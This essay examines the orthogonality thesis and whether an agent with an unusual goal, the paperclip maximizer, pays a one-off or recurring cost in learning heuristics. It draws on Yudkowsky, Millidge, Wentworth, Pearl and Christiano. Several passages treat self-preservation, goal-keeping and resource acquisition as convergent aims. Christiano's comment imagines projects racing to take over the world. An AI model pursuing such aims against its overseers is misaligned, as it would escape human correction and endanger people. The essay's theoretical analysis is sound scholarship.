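# General learning ability and the one-time cost of unusual goals

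## What an unusual goal might cost an intelligent agent

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph and claims that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. A very intelligent agent could therefore have a goal that everyone else finds pointless. The thesis has mattered most to people who worry about advanced AI, because it implies that making a machine more intelligent does not by itself make it kind.

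An agent may be possible in principle and still be hard to make. Real agents have limited time, memory and computing power, and much of their competence consists of rules of thumb. Some critics of the thesis argue that an agent learns those rules while pursuing particular goals, so an agent with a strange goal cannot simply borrow the competence of others and needs extra resources to become capable. The reply is that such an agent can first learn what every goal requires, then use that learning to work out rules of thumb for its own goal. If so, it needs the extra resources only once, and they look smaller and smaller beside everything else the agent can do.

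The standard example of an unusual goal is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a paper that Bostrom published in 2003. Paperclips are this agent's *final goal*, the thing it wants for its own sake. It wants steel, electricity and money only as means, and would drop any of them if they stopped leading to paperclips. The goal is *unusual* because it is far from the goals of the agent's training tasks, teachers and rivals. People who make paperclips do it for profit and stop when the market has enough. Almost nothing the agent could read, copy or compete against is aimed at maximizing the number of paperclips.

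A *heuristic* is a learned rule of thumb that gives a good enough choice without working out all the consequences. One for the paperclip agent might be "Buy wire when the price drops well below its average for the year." Some of what the agent needs has nothing to do with wire. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation, keeping one's goals and acquiring resources among them. A *convergent skill* is an ability that also helps with almost any final goal, such as modelling the world, planning or raising money. Philosophers disagree about which aims are convergent. J. Dmitri Gallow, for instance, accepts that some are but denies that seeking power is one of them. The dispute about cost depends only on there being enough convergent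 skills to matter.

One convergent skill, *general learning ability*, is especially important to the argument below. It is the capacity to acquire new skills and heuristics for tasks the agent was not prepared for. Knowing metallurgy would help the paperclip agent run a wire mill, while general learning ability would let it become good, over time, at a trade it had never heard of.

### Weak and strong orthogonality

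Whether an unusual goal adds difficulty matters to only one of the two versions of the thesis that Eliezer Yudkowsky separates in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The other version, *weak orthogonality*, is the claim that an agent of any intelligence with almost any goal could exist. People can work out how to make paperclips with a reasonable amount of thought, so at least one possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them, and one is enough. Weak orthogonality therefore holds even if some designs can't easily be given such a goal. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily rebuild to care about objects in the world.

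*Strong orthogonality* is the claim that an intelligent agent with an unusual goal is no harder to make than its goal is to achieve. On this view, an agent that wants paperclips need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and its only difficulty is working out which course of action leads to many paperclips. Yudkowsky's test is whether the same mind would make more paperclips if it were paid a fortune for each one. The claim exempts impossible goals, such as wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. Yudkowsky also exempts goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

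(The labels are not uniform across the literature. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the strong thesis holds that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any environment, and the weak thesis that each pairing is compatible with some environment. Yudkowsky's usage is the one that bears on cost.)

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) suggests a helpful way to make "no harder" precise, using the length of computer code. On this reading, the code for an agent with a given intelligence and a given goal should be about as long as the code for the intelligence, plus the code that specifies the goal, plus a constant. But code length is only one measure of difficulty, and a short program might still need an enormous amount of training before it could do anything. The argument about heuristics concerns learning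 and computation, so those are the quantities to measure.

The objection is *entanglement*, the condition in which an agent's goals cannot be separated from its learned heuristics, so that changing one damages the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) counts heuristics as part of intelligence, alongside knowledge and reasoning ability, and calls the idea of an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic. Taylor argues that perfect rationality in a complicated world requires more computing power than anyone has, so any agent with less than perfect intelligence takes shortcuts. Shortcuts learned in pursuing one goal may work badly for another.

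If all of that is right, a capable paperclip agent takes more resources to build than its rivals. This is compatible with weak orthogonality, which holds only that such an agent is possible, even if it takes a thousand times more. Strong orthogonality holds that the unusual goal requires no extra resources, so even a modest increase would refute it. This is why entanglement threatens the strong form first, and why critics often accept the weak form. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a genius paperclip maker is possible and disputes only that one would survive realistic training and competition. Bostrom had already noted in a footnote that a logically possible combination is not necessarily easy to build in practice. Taylor thinks the weak form is in doubt too, since some ways of valuing things may cap an agent's intelligence. One commenter on her essay answered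 that any coherent goal whose concepts closely match reality should still be reachable along some path of learning. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the path would be longer, which is what the dispute over the strong form is about.

Strong orthogonality allows for any difficulty that belongs to the goal itself. If learning to run a wire mill takes anybody fifty hours, a paperclip agent that spends fifty hours on it has not been penalized for *wanting* paperclips, since an agent hired to make them would have spent the same time. This passes Yudkowsky's test. But a rival whose goal is profit, and whose teachers gave it a store of commercial heuristics, starts fifty hours ahead. An unusual goal might therefore put an agent at a disadvantage even if strong orthogonality, strictly read, holds. The cost model below measures the gap between the unusual agent and its rival, because people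 mean that gap when they say that strange goals are expensive.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The clearest explanation of why competence would come attached to a goal uses a distinction that the researcher Beren Millidge drew in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. *Direct optimisation* means choosing by searching through options and their consequences at the moment of decision. A chess program does this when it builds a tree of possible moves and replies, looks some way ahead and picks the best first move. *Amortised optimisation* means doing the slow search in advance and storing the results as a fast learned policy, a rule that takes in a situation and gives out an action. A player who sees a good move at a glance is doing something closer to this.

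The word "amortised" is used because the computing needed for training is spread over later decisions. In a made-up example, a search uses 100 units of computing per decision, while training a policy uses 10,000 units and each decision made with it uses 1. After *n* decisions, the search has used 100*n* units and the policy 10,000 + *n*. From the 102nd decision onward, the policy's total is lower, and after a million decisions it is about a hundredth of the search's total.

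According to Millidge, a stored policy can't be trusted far outside the situations its training covered, and it needs a great deal of data. A chess policy needs millions of games, whereas a chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing. But the search tree grows exponentially with depth, and search does worst where there are very many possible actions, a lot of chance or much hidden information. Good systems tend to combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, used a learned policy to decide which branches to search first. People also combine them. They rely on habit when a task is familiar or they have too much on their minds, and plan step by step when something is new and they have the energy.

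Goals play very different roles in the two kinds of optimisation. A pure planner has a model of the world, a search procedure and a *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines the agent's task. Replacing only the reward function turns a profit-seeking planner into a paperclip-seeking one. Yudkowsky points out that theorists can write down exact formulas for such planners with unlimited computing power, and that the goal in these formulas can be chosen freely. There is little left to dispute about those agents, and the contentious questions concern agents with too little computing power to search every time.

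An agent that stored its answers instead may have to learn them again when its goal changes. Suppose it has a tonne of steel wire, which it can sell as it is for £900 or bend into a million paperclips and sell for £800. (The prices are made up; a paperclip weighs about a gram.) Training on profit has taught the agent to value selling the wire at 900 and bending it at 800, so it sells the wire. If the reward then changes to the number of paperclips in existence, the stored values still favour selling the wire, which now earns nothing, while bending it would earn a million. The agent can't work out from 900 and 800 how many paperclips each action makes, so it has to learn that again or use a model of the world, if it kept one. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) makes the general point that a policy learned for one reward function may be really bad under another.

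Mixing stored policies does not help much either. Goals combine well with new knowledge, according to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), and this is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. But combining rational behaviours directly does not in general give a rational one. For example, an agent that alternated between a good policy for profit and a good policy for paperclips would buy wire one day and sell it the next.

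A stored policy can still be useful under a new goal. The profit-seeker also learned to keep its machines in repair, pay the electricity bill and hold some cash in reserve, and a paperclip agent should do all three. The stored policy fails only where the old and new goals require different actions, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

Millidge's objection to orthogonality concerns agents that can switch between arbitrary goals while they run, an ability he argues takes a lot of resources. He doesn't dispute that someone could design an agent for any goal. Our paperclip agent doesn't need to switch, because its goal stays the same. But if it learns its heuristics from tasks and teachers devoted to other ends, it starts with shortcuts suited to those ends, much like the profit-seeker whose reward function has just changed.

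### The proposal in three steps

The reply to entanglement accepts most of this and changes the order in which the agent learns things:

1. The agent acquires convergent skills, general learning ability among them.
2. It uses those skills to learn the heuristics that suit its own goal.
3. As its total capability grows, what it spent on its own heuristics becomes a small part of the whole.

In the first step, the paperclip agent learns physics, planning, several languages, some accountancy and, most importantly, how to get good at an unfamiliar job. None of this is specific to paperclips, and the agent can learn it from tasks that other people set for their own purposes. In the second step, it starts work at the wire mill. It has no stored answers, so it uses its model of the world to search for actions that would lead to more paperclips, which is slow and takes a lot of effort. It tries some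 of these actions, keeps what works, and soon runs the mill by habit, as any experienced manager would.

The agent's heuristics for running a mill are still entangled with its goal of making paperclips, and if someone changed that goal to profit, it would have to relearn a good part of them. But this no longer counts against the agent, because paperclips are its own goal. The proposal therefore requires only that the agent's capacity to produce heuristics for whatever goal it has is not tied to any particular goal. It doesn't require goals and heuristics to be separable in general.

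In the LessWrong discussion beneath Ruthenis's essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, the part of an agent that does this is called a *heuristic generator*. Ruthenis imagines an environment so varied that no limited memory could hold all the rules of thumb an agent would need there, so the agent would have to derive new ones as it went along. Ruthenis regards having a heuristic generator as more or less the same thing as general intelligence. A critic who disagreed with much of the essay asked why an agent could not use the generator as a temporary subroutine, feeding in what it knows and currently wants, storing the heuristics that come out, and then going back to what it was doing. This is almost exactly the second step of the proposal. Ruthenis expected training to point the generator towards the training reward, or something close to it, while the critic expected it to serve whatever the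 agent happened to want. The proposal works for an agent with an unusual goal only if the critic is right about this.

The first two steps describe things an agent might do, and one can ask whether a given agent does them. The third is a claim about proportions, and it does not follow from the first two. An agent could learn general skills and use them to master wire mills and every other trade it met, while the resources needed for its own heuristics still grew as fast as everything else.

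### A cost model with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the third step requires. The units could be hours of training, computing time or anything else that is scarce. Suppose general skills take *G* = 1000 units to learn for any agent. Each *domain*, meaning a field of activity such as metalworking, shipping or negotiation, also requires some goal-specific heuristics. These take 10 units for an agent with a usual goal, which can draw on teachers, examples and tasks already directed at that goal, and 50 for an agent with an unusual goal, which has to work them out for itself. If these amounts are the same in every domain, the total for *n* domains is 1000 + 10*n* for the first agent and 1000 + 50*n* for the second.

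| Domains | Usual goal | Unusual goal | Extra cost of the unusual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1010 | 1050 | about 4% |
| 100, each at the full price | 2000 | 6000 | 200%, or three times the total |
| 100, each 10% cheaper than the last | about 1100 | about 1500 | about 36% |

With a single domain, the proposal looks obviously right. The unusual agent spends five times as much on heuristics, but these are such a small part of its budget that its total spending barely changes. This is a *one-off cost*, which the agent incurs once for having its goal. With a hundred domains that each require full spending on heuristics, the extra spending is a *recurring cost*, and the proposal looks obviously wrong. As the number of domains increases further, general skills make up a smaller share of the budget, and the ratio of the unusual agent's total spending to an ordinary agent's rises from three towards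 five.

The last row shows what happens if experience in one domain makes the next one easier. The unusual agent needs 50 units for the first domain, 45 for the second, 40.5 for the third, and so on. These amounts never add up to more than 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500, and the usual agent's never add up to more than 100, so the gap can't grow beyond 400 however many domains they enter. If *G* keeps rising, the relative penalty shrinks towards zero. The size of the penalty depends heavily on how quickly the amounts fall, though. If each domain needs only 1% less than the last, the totals after a hundred domains are about 4170 and 1630, so the unusual agent needs more than two and a half times as much as the usual one.

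The proposal can also hold when each new domain takes as much learning as the first, provided general skills grow along with the number of domains. If *G* is a hundred times larger, at 100,000, and all hundred domains still take the full amount of learning, the totals are 105,000 and 101,000, and the penalty is back to 4%. So "the cost shrinks beside total capability" is true if the shared part of an agent's competence grows faster than the goal-specific part, and false if it doesn't. We can't tell which is the case just from knowing that the agent is very capable overall.

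The model gives both agents the same *G*, which treats general skills as equally useful whatever an agent wants. If a tenth of those skills suited only the usual goals, the paperclip agent would need another 100 units of learning to replace them before entering its first domain, and its penalty there would be about 14% instead of 4%. The evidence to look for is therefore how much skill different goals share.

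General learning ability should lower the figure of 50, because a good learner needs fewer examples and less trial and error. If it fell to 15 while the usual agent's figure stayed at 10, the penalty across a hundred domains that each require the full amount would drop from 200% to 25%. The penalty therefore depends on how much effort a capable learner needs to master an unfamiliar goal, and on whether the same ability also reduces its rival's effort.

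The extra effort can recur when an agent enters a new domain, and also when its heuristics go out of date. An agent that had to relearn one domain from scratch every year for a hundred years would spend as much effort as one that learned a hundred domains once. If the agent couldn't store its answers at all, it would have to search again at every decision.

Finally, the model doesn't account for the chance that the agent stops wanting paperclips. In the first step, the agent does most of its learning on tasks unrelated to its final goal. If that learning changed the goal, the agent would still go on to the second step and acquire heuristics for the new goal, perhaps with little further learning.

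## The case that a general learner pays the cost only once

People often work competently towards ends they don't share. A lawyer can draft a good will for a client whose wishes she finds absurd. Defenders of strong orthogonality think that if skill at a task doesn't depend on caring about the result, then an agent that cares about an odd result shouldn't be less skilled for it. They support this with a thought experiment about hired paperclip makers and an account of how a single planner can serve many goals. Both depend on the agent still wanting paperclips once it has finished learning, which critics dispute.

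### The paid paperclip maker

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that powerful aliens arrive and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. The offer would be strange, but people would know how to respond. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and look for a plan that produced a great many. They would build wire mills and hire engineers. They would also grow food, since people need to eat to make paperclips. They could do all this without caring about paperclips for their own sake.

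How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on why anyone is asking. So there could be an agent that asks the same questions and acts on the answers without being paid, simply because it wants paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as you would be for pay, even if you were superintelligent.

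The aliens' payment separates the difficulty of achieving a goal, which the thesis allows, from any difficulty that comes with wanting it. If the aliens offered a fortune for making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero, we would have no idea how to begin, and neither would an agent that wanted this for its own sake. A gap in performance between a hired mind and one that wants the result would count against the thesis. For example, if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they are, a hired mind without that blind spot would outperform it. Yudkowsky also accepts that the thesis would be in trouble if an agent with an unusual goal had special difficulty staying committed to it or designing successors that shared it.

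The hired people would still need heuristics, and they would learn new ones at the mill. They would be carrying out the second step of the proposal, motivated by payment instead of desire.

Yudkowsky points out a gap in this argument. An agent with limited time has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and that choice seems to depend on what the agent wants. An agent could judge facts about paperclips very well and still lose to its rivals because it never learned about anything else.

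### Science as a means

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip agent with no curiosity would not fall behind agents that study nature for the love of it. A common objection is that the agent would neglect subjects like electromagnetism because they don't interest it. But anyone who says this has described a better way to make paperclips, which is to study electromagnetism for a while. If the agent is at least as good as the objector at judging what leads to more paperclips, it will notice this too and do the research as a means to that end.

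*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how an agent could seek out useful information without feeling curious. The useful part of curiosity is what decision theorists call the *value of information*, roughly how much better an agent expects to do if it finds something out first. In an invented example, a mill makes a million paperclips a day and will run for another 1000 days. Closing it for ten days to test a new alloy would lose ten million paperclips. If the test has a one in ten chance of finding a way to raise output by a fifth, the expected gain over the remaining 990 days is 19.8 million, so the agent runs the test. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected gain is about four million, and the agent keeps the mill open. A metallurgist who loved alloys might run the test even at those odds,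 and would then expect to make fewer paperclips.

One objection is that the most valuable discoveries are often ones whose value nobody could have estimated in advance, as when someone digs up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. But the person who digs has instincts about which oddities deserve attention, and evolution shaped those instincts because they tended to be useful. An agent without them could look at past cases, form the general idea of information that turns out to be useful for unforeseen reasons, and set aside some time to pursue it. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom but look into discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. It could also revise this policy as results came in, which evolution does very slowly. Human curiosity evolved long before physics existed, and many students still find the real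 explanation of lightning duller than the story about Thor.

On this account, curiosity is a heuristic that evolution worked out in advance, much like the stored policies that Millidge calls amortised. An agent with an unusual goal can store a similar heuristic, and most of it will be the same for every goal, because strange noises are worth investigating whatever the agent wants. Some of it will depend on the goal, since a paperclip agent should follow up a rumour about cheap steel sooner than one about a lost poem. In the cost model, then, most of what an agent needs to investigate well belongs to the 1000 units that every agent spends.

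If Anyone Builds It allows that real systems may be messier than this. An AI that trainers rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own drives to explore, as people do. The supplement predicts that such an agent might well replace those drives with the calculation, because the calculation wastes less effort.

### One more link in the chain

An agent that does science, earns money and builds factories only to make paperclips has to keep checking that these activities still serve that goal. An agent that liked hoarding resources for its own sake could skip the check. If the check takes a lot of time or computation, the paperclip agent will lose to the hoarding agent in every competition for resources, however clever it is.

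*Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a companion to Yudkowsky's article on orthogonality on the website Arbital, addresses this objection. It begins with the nested subgoals that any large project involves. To fill the universe with paperclips, an agent needs to control matter. To get the matter it must explore, to explore it must build probes, and to build probes it must gather materials. About twenty levels further down, it is laying rails for a cart of titanium and moving a lever upward. At each level the agent has to choose a method that doesn't undermine the goals above it. For example, it shouldn't build the probes out of the only paperclip factory.

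The hoarder has to do almost all of this too. It also needs probes, materials and rails, and it has to stop its small plans from wrecking its large ones. A mind that couldn't do that couldn't win a game of Go or cross a room. So the paperclip agent's extra work is one more condition at the end of a long chain. On the small tasks the two agents do the same thing, since laying rails takes little thought about what the titanium is for. The best chess programs work in a similar way. They look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, and they protect the queen or control the centre when that helps, rather than having a separate part devoted to each.

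The article then supposes that for some goals the checking does add 5% to an agent's computing. Its example is the goal of a universe of flourishing lives, which might require the agent to make sure that none of its own calculations were conscious. Such an agent would accept the extra computing. Building hoarders to do the work with less computing would not be worth it, since they would never give the resources back.

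That seems right, but an extra cost of 5% on every decision recurs. It comes to 50 units for an agent that uses 1,000 and 50,000 for one that uses a million, so its share of the total never falls. The chain argument gives good reason to expect the extra cost to be small, but the third step of the proposal requires it to shrink as a proportion of what the agent can do.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised nearly the same point in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. Yudkowsky had asked whether they could agree that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano answered that he had been thinking of a stricter standard, under which efficiency approaches 100% as the agent becomes more sophisticated. He thought it "clearly crazy" to be 99% confident that the thesis meets such a standard, and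 said he would call the thesis only "very likely" even if 50% efficiency were enough.

His reasons were tentative. One was that a system's medium-scale behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that no generic competence could serve every goal. An agent with a more complicated goal would then have to do at least slightly more work throughout. Another was that agents may need constant effort to stop their internal processes from drifting towards self-promotion, and an agent that doesn't mind the drift can save that effort. He thought both difficulties were more likely to affect human values than the goal of making paperclips, which suggests that the extra work comes from a goal being complicated rather than unusual.

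Christiano, however, didn't think a small loss would matter much. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, each with productivity that varies by luck, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. Over a longer race, the luck would average out and the handicap would matter more. He called the loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. An agent with an unusual goal could therefore fail the strict test and still be a serious competitor.

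### Goal in, plan out

So far the argument has shown that a capable mind could use its abilities for an odd goal, but it hasn't explained what those abilities are or why they should be so easy to redirect. The fullest attempt at an explanation is *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022). He begins with a colleague called Benito, who over a couple of years had to build a prototype of an office, settle neighbours' complaints at a party, find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito did most of these things only once, and he did a decent job. People can work out how to achieve nearly any goal they are given.

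Wentworth calls the planning part of this ability *general-purpose search*. It is any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or serves the goal well. It doesn't have to handle every possible problem, which no efficient process could do, and it doesn't include gathering information or carrying out the plan. Its most important feature for this dispute is that it is *retargetable*, meaning someone can give the same process a different goal without rebuilding it.

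This would be of little use if general-purpose search had to list every possible plan and reject the bad ones, because there are far too many plans. Wentworth says people rarely work like that. Someone planning a trip to the shops notices that there are a dozen shops around, so the choice of shop can wait, and that her week is very full, so she needs to find a free hour first. Then she remembers the frozen food and picks an hour when she will be going straight home. She has considered a few features of the plan and left the rest for later.

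The planner also calls itself on smaller problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finding program looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento. A planner that works this way must constantly accept goals that differ from its final goal. This is probably the best argument in the post for the proposal. An agent that wants only paperclips still has to plan for goals such as "get a permit for the mill" and "repair the furnace by Thursday". If it can do that, it already has most of the abilities it would need to plan for other agents' goals.

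The blogger nostalgebraist similarly describes capabilities as tools that an agent can use for many different subgoals. The paperclip agent can use its negotiating skill to buy wire, rent a warehouse and settle a lawsuit, and a profit-seeker would use the same skill on the same occasions. The two agents differ mostly in their subgoals, and the goal-specific learning that the proposal describes would largely consist of working out what those subgoals are.

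### The maze

Wentworth argues that an agent doesn't need a new set of heuristics for every new goal. Nobody can plan efficiently without heuristics, and a rule that helps with routes doesn't help with moderating an online debate. But "there exist general-purpose methods for generating heuristics", and the resulting heuristics usually depend much more on the agent's environment than on its exact goal.

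The method he describes is *problem relaxation*. An agent ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easy problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the original. The shopper did this when she looked for a free hour and briefly ignored everything else. The idea is much older than the post. Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, proposed that people discover heuristics by consulting simplified models of a problem, and outlined how a computer might do the same.

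The clearest example is a maze. The walls make the shortest route hard to find, but without them it would be a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. No real route can be shorter than that line, so the remaining distance is at least the line's length.

For example, suppose an agent is at a junction in a maze of square cells, and its destination is six cells east and eight cells north. One corridor leads north and another leads south. Two cells up the northern corridor, the destination is about 8.5 cells away in a straight line, and two cells down the southern one, it is about 11.7 cells away. Adding the two cells walked gives 10.5 for the north and 13.7 for the south, so the agent explores north first. If the northern corridor winds so much that its total rises above 13.7, the agent goes back and tries the south. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, works this way. Pearl explains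 that A* is certain to find the shortest route when its estimate of the remaining distance never exceeds the true distance.

If the destination moves to six cells east and eight cells south, the two figures change places and the agent explores south first. It doesn't have to learn anything new, because its rule is to prefer the corridor that leaves less straight-line distance to the destination, wherever that is. The values that the profit-seeker had stored for its wire depended on its goal of profit, whereas the straight-line rule depends on a fact about the environment, that a wall can lengthen a journey but never shorten one.

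Wentworth thinks this pattern is common because the constraints in an environment stay the same while goals change. The laws of physics and the laws of the land apply to every plan, and everyone has limited time, money and carrying capacity. The same few shortages tend to limit very different projects, so heuristics based on those shortages are useful for all of them. If a person is shortest of time, for example, "find a free slot first" is a good rule for planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Wentworth adds that an agent can also store its solutions to common smaller problems and reuse them for other goals.

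### Why a learner would acquire a general planner

Even if a general planner could exist, a learner might not acquire one. Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions, and that a single planner that handles many problems is smaller than a set of separate routines, so training on varied enough tasks should produce the planner. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued in an earlier post that training doesn't select for search inside a model, replied that the account of heuristic generators had moved him substantially towards expecting search. He still rejected the argument from compactness. He said that if training favoured small solutions, engineers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 ten or a hundred times, but in practice they managed about twofold before its performance collapsed.

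In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ruthenis offered a reason that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any that have come up before, so they could not have memorised a good response. If failure in such situations is fatal, only agents that can solve new problems will survive. The pressure is stronger still if agents have to do well in whole environments that are new to them, and Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose this way. Wentworth agreed that this was an important point and that his post had missed it.

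Ruthenis's argument is convincing about new situations, but new goals are a separate matter. A wolf looking for food in a strange forest has to solve new problems, but its goal is still to find food. Selection of this kind could produce a very flexible problem-solver with one fixed goal, and Ruthenis and other commenters have disagreed about what that goal would be. Wentworth's point about smaller problems helps here, since the wolf's search for food includes crossing a river and avoiding a bear, but these problems all arise in the search for food. Experiments would have to show how well a planner trained on them could pursue a completely different goal.

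### Goals that don't fit the maze

The maze example is less general than it looks. Every goal in it has the form "reach X", so the straight-line rule works for any destination. Leon Lang, summarising the post in a comment, added the qualification that heuristics are independent of the goal "at least for similar types of goals". Wentworth's own examples also compare similar goals. Driving to one city is much like driving to another, and scheduling a meeting is much like scheduling a trip to the cinema.

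If the agent is instead a fugitive who wants to stay out of sight in the maze, the walls become the most useful things in it, and a rule that ignores them is worse than no rule. The environment hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the goal. A heuristic made by relaxing a problem depends on which constraints the agent can safely ignore, and that depends partly on its goal.

One of Pearl's own examples has a different form of goal in a similar setting. A travelling salesman has to visit every city once and return home as cheaply as possible. The air distance to any one city doesn't measure how good a tour is, because he has no single destination. Pearl shows that relaxation still works but produces a different heuristic. The rest of the tour has to be a connected path that passes through each remaining city without branching. Dropping the rule against branching gives the cheapest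 network that joins the cities, and its cost is an underestimate of the cost of the tour. Keeping that rule but no longer requiring the path to be connected gives a set of separate loops, whose cost is also an underestimate.

So when the goal changes form, the old heuristic fails but the method of producing heuristics still works. This hurts the proposal less than it may seem to, because the second step was about the method. Much of the old knowledge also survives. The salesman only has to learn something new about choosing the order of the cities, and the straight-line rule works as well as ever for each drive from one city to the next.

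Pearl warns, though, that some relaxed problems are no easier than the original. In his example, a player slides numbered tiles around a small board. Letting tiles also jump diagonally may shorten the solution, but it adds moves to consider at every turn. Letting tiles slide over one another works better, because each can then go straight to its place and the player only has to add up the distances. Someone has to see that the second change helps and the first may not. Lang similarly thought that "relax the problem", as used in Wentworth's account, is not a clear instruction unless the agent already has some sense of how the problem naturally divides up. Pearl suggested that a computer could search for the right simplification by removing and refining constraints until the problem fell into nearly separate parts. That search takes time, and an agent whose goal has an unfamiliar form would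 have to do more of it.

Making as many paperclips as possible is probably not a very unfamiliar form of goal, since people have plenty of experience producing a lot of something. A goal that reversed common shortages would be a harder case for Wentworth's argument. If an agent wanted to own as little as possible, most of what businesses have learned about saving money would lead it away from its goal. It could still use what they have learned about law, accountancy and human nature, but it couldn't simply adopt their rules.

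### What the hired paperclip maker already knows

An engineer who accepts the aliens' offer at forty can already read, do arithmetic, and manage a budget. She knows a good deal of physics and has a rough idea of whom to ask about steel. She can also visit an existing paperclip factory. She needs to learn only what is specific to making paperclips on an enormous scale, so it is no surprise that she succeeds.

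In the cost model, the engineer has already used her 1000 units on general skills by the time the aliens arrive, and she seems to need few more for heuristics specific to the new goal. This holds even without the factories. Suppose the aliens paid for river pebbles that weigh a prime number of grams. No industry produces these, and no school teaches the subject. The engineer would buy a good set of scales, sort pebbles for an afternoon, and then realise she could grind the others down to the right weight. I suspect most readers could set up the same business.

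The thought experiment is good evidence for the second step of the proposal, but much weaker evidence about how an agent with that goal becomes capable. The engineer learned to read because adults praised her for it, and she learned physics because she liked it or wanted a job. The thought experiment changes her goal to making paperclips only after a human upbringing has made her capable.

An agent that wants paperclips from its first day but knows nothing can't tell that studying for twenty years would let it make far more of them. Yudkowsky's reply about science applies to an agent that can judge the consequences of research at least as well as we can, and a beginner can't. Human infants learn anyway because evolution gave them drives that make learning enjoyable long before they understand its uses.

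A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay that defends the same view of science as a means, raised this point. The commenter granted that a superintelligent agent can plan to behave curiously, but asked, "how do you get there?" The commenter expected powerful AI systems to have drives to explore by default, because such drives are an effective way to help a learner improve before it can see what the improvement is for.

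Another commenter thought that special drives were unnecessary, because a learning system will come to explore if, and only if, exploring increases its reward in training. For exploring to help, the system has to meet enough novelty, be able to use what it finds, remember it, and last long enough for the learning to be worthwhile. Many artificial systems don't need to explore much themselves, because they can learn from records of what people have already tried or share their experience with one another. The commenter gave play as an example. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into it, but engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat, which then needs only a few seconds or minutes to adjust to its body.

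The paperclip agent could start from a copy of another system that had already used the 1000 units to learn general skills. It would then need very few resources for the first step of the proposal. But the other system would have learned its skills by pursuing rewards that other people had chosen, and few of those rewards would have been for paperclips.

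## The case that the cost returns with every new task

The engineer who took up the aliens' offer had half a lifetime of general learning to draw on and only one new trade to learn. An agent that keeps entering new trades starts behind every time if each trade requires heuristics suited to its own goal and the rivals there already have them. The basic reason to expect this, given in Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive*, is that an agent can't be ready for every goal and also be as efficient as a specialist.

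### What a specialist never learns

Millidge starts by contrasting a planner, which is slow but can take any reward function, with a stored policy, which is fast but fits only one. Engineers can go further and train an agent *end to end*, so that a single network learns to choose actions directly from its observations, guided only by reward. Such a network learns only the facts about the world that affect its reward, so it lacks facts that would matter only for other goals.

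Suppose an agent buys scrap metal for resale, and the price depends on the weight and the kind of metal. Whether a piece bends without snapping doesn't affect the price, so the agent could make a million purchases without learning which pieces bend. If its goal then became making paperclips, it couldn't work this out from its past purchases, because it never recorded the relevant facts. It would have to go back and test the metal. An agent that had kept a full model of the metal could find its new policy by searching again, without any new tests.

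Keeping everything requires far more storage. Suppose each piece of scrap has twenty yes-or-no properties, and the agent stores a separate estimate for every combination that might matter. If its goal depends on three of the properties, it needs eight estimates. To be ready for goals that might depend on any of the twenty, it needs more than a million. An agent that guessed which ten properties most goals depend on would need 1,024, but it couldn't handle a goal that depended on one of the others.

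Millidge concludes that designs lie along a curve where more generality means less efficiency. Complete separation of goals from competence is one end of the curve, and he doesn't think people or powerful neural networks are there. He thinks the slope matters most. We might end up with a few general systems if a very capable system loses little efficiency by being general, and with a very large number of narrow ones if it loses a lot.

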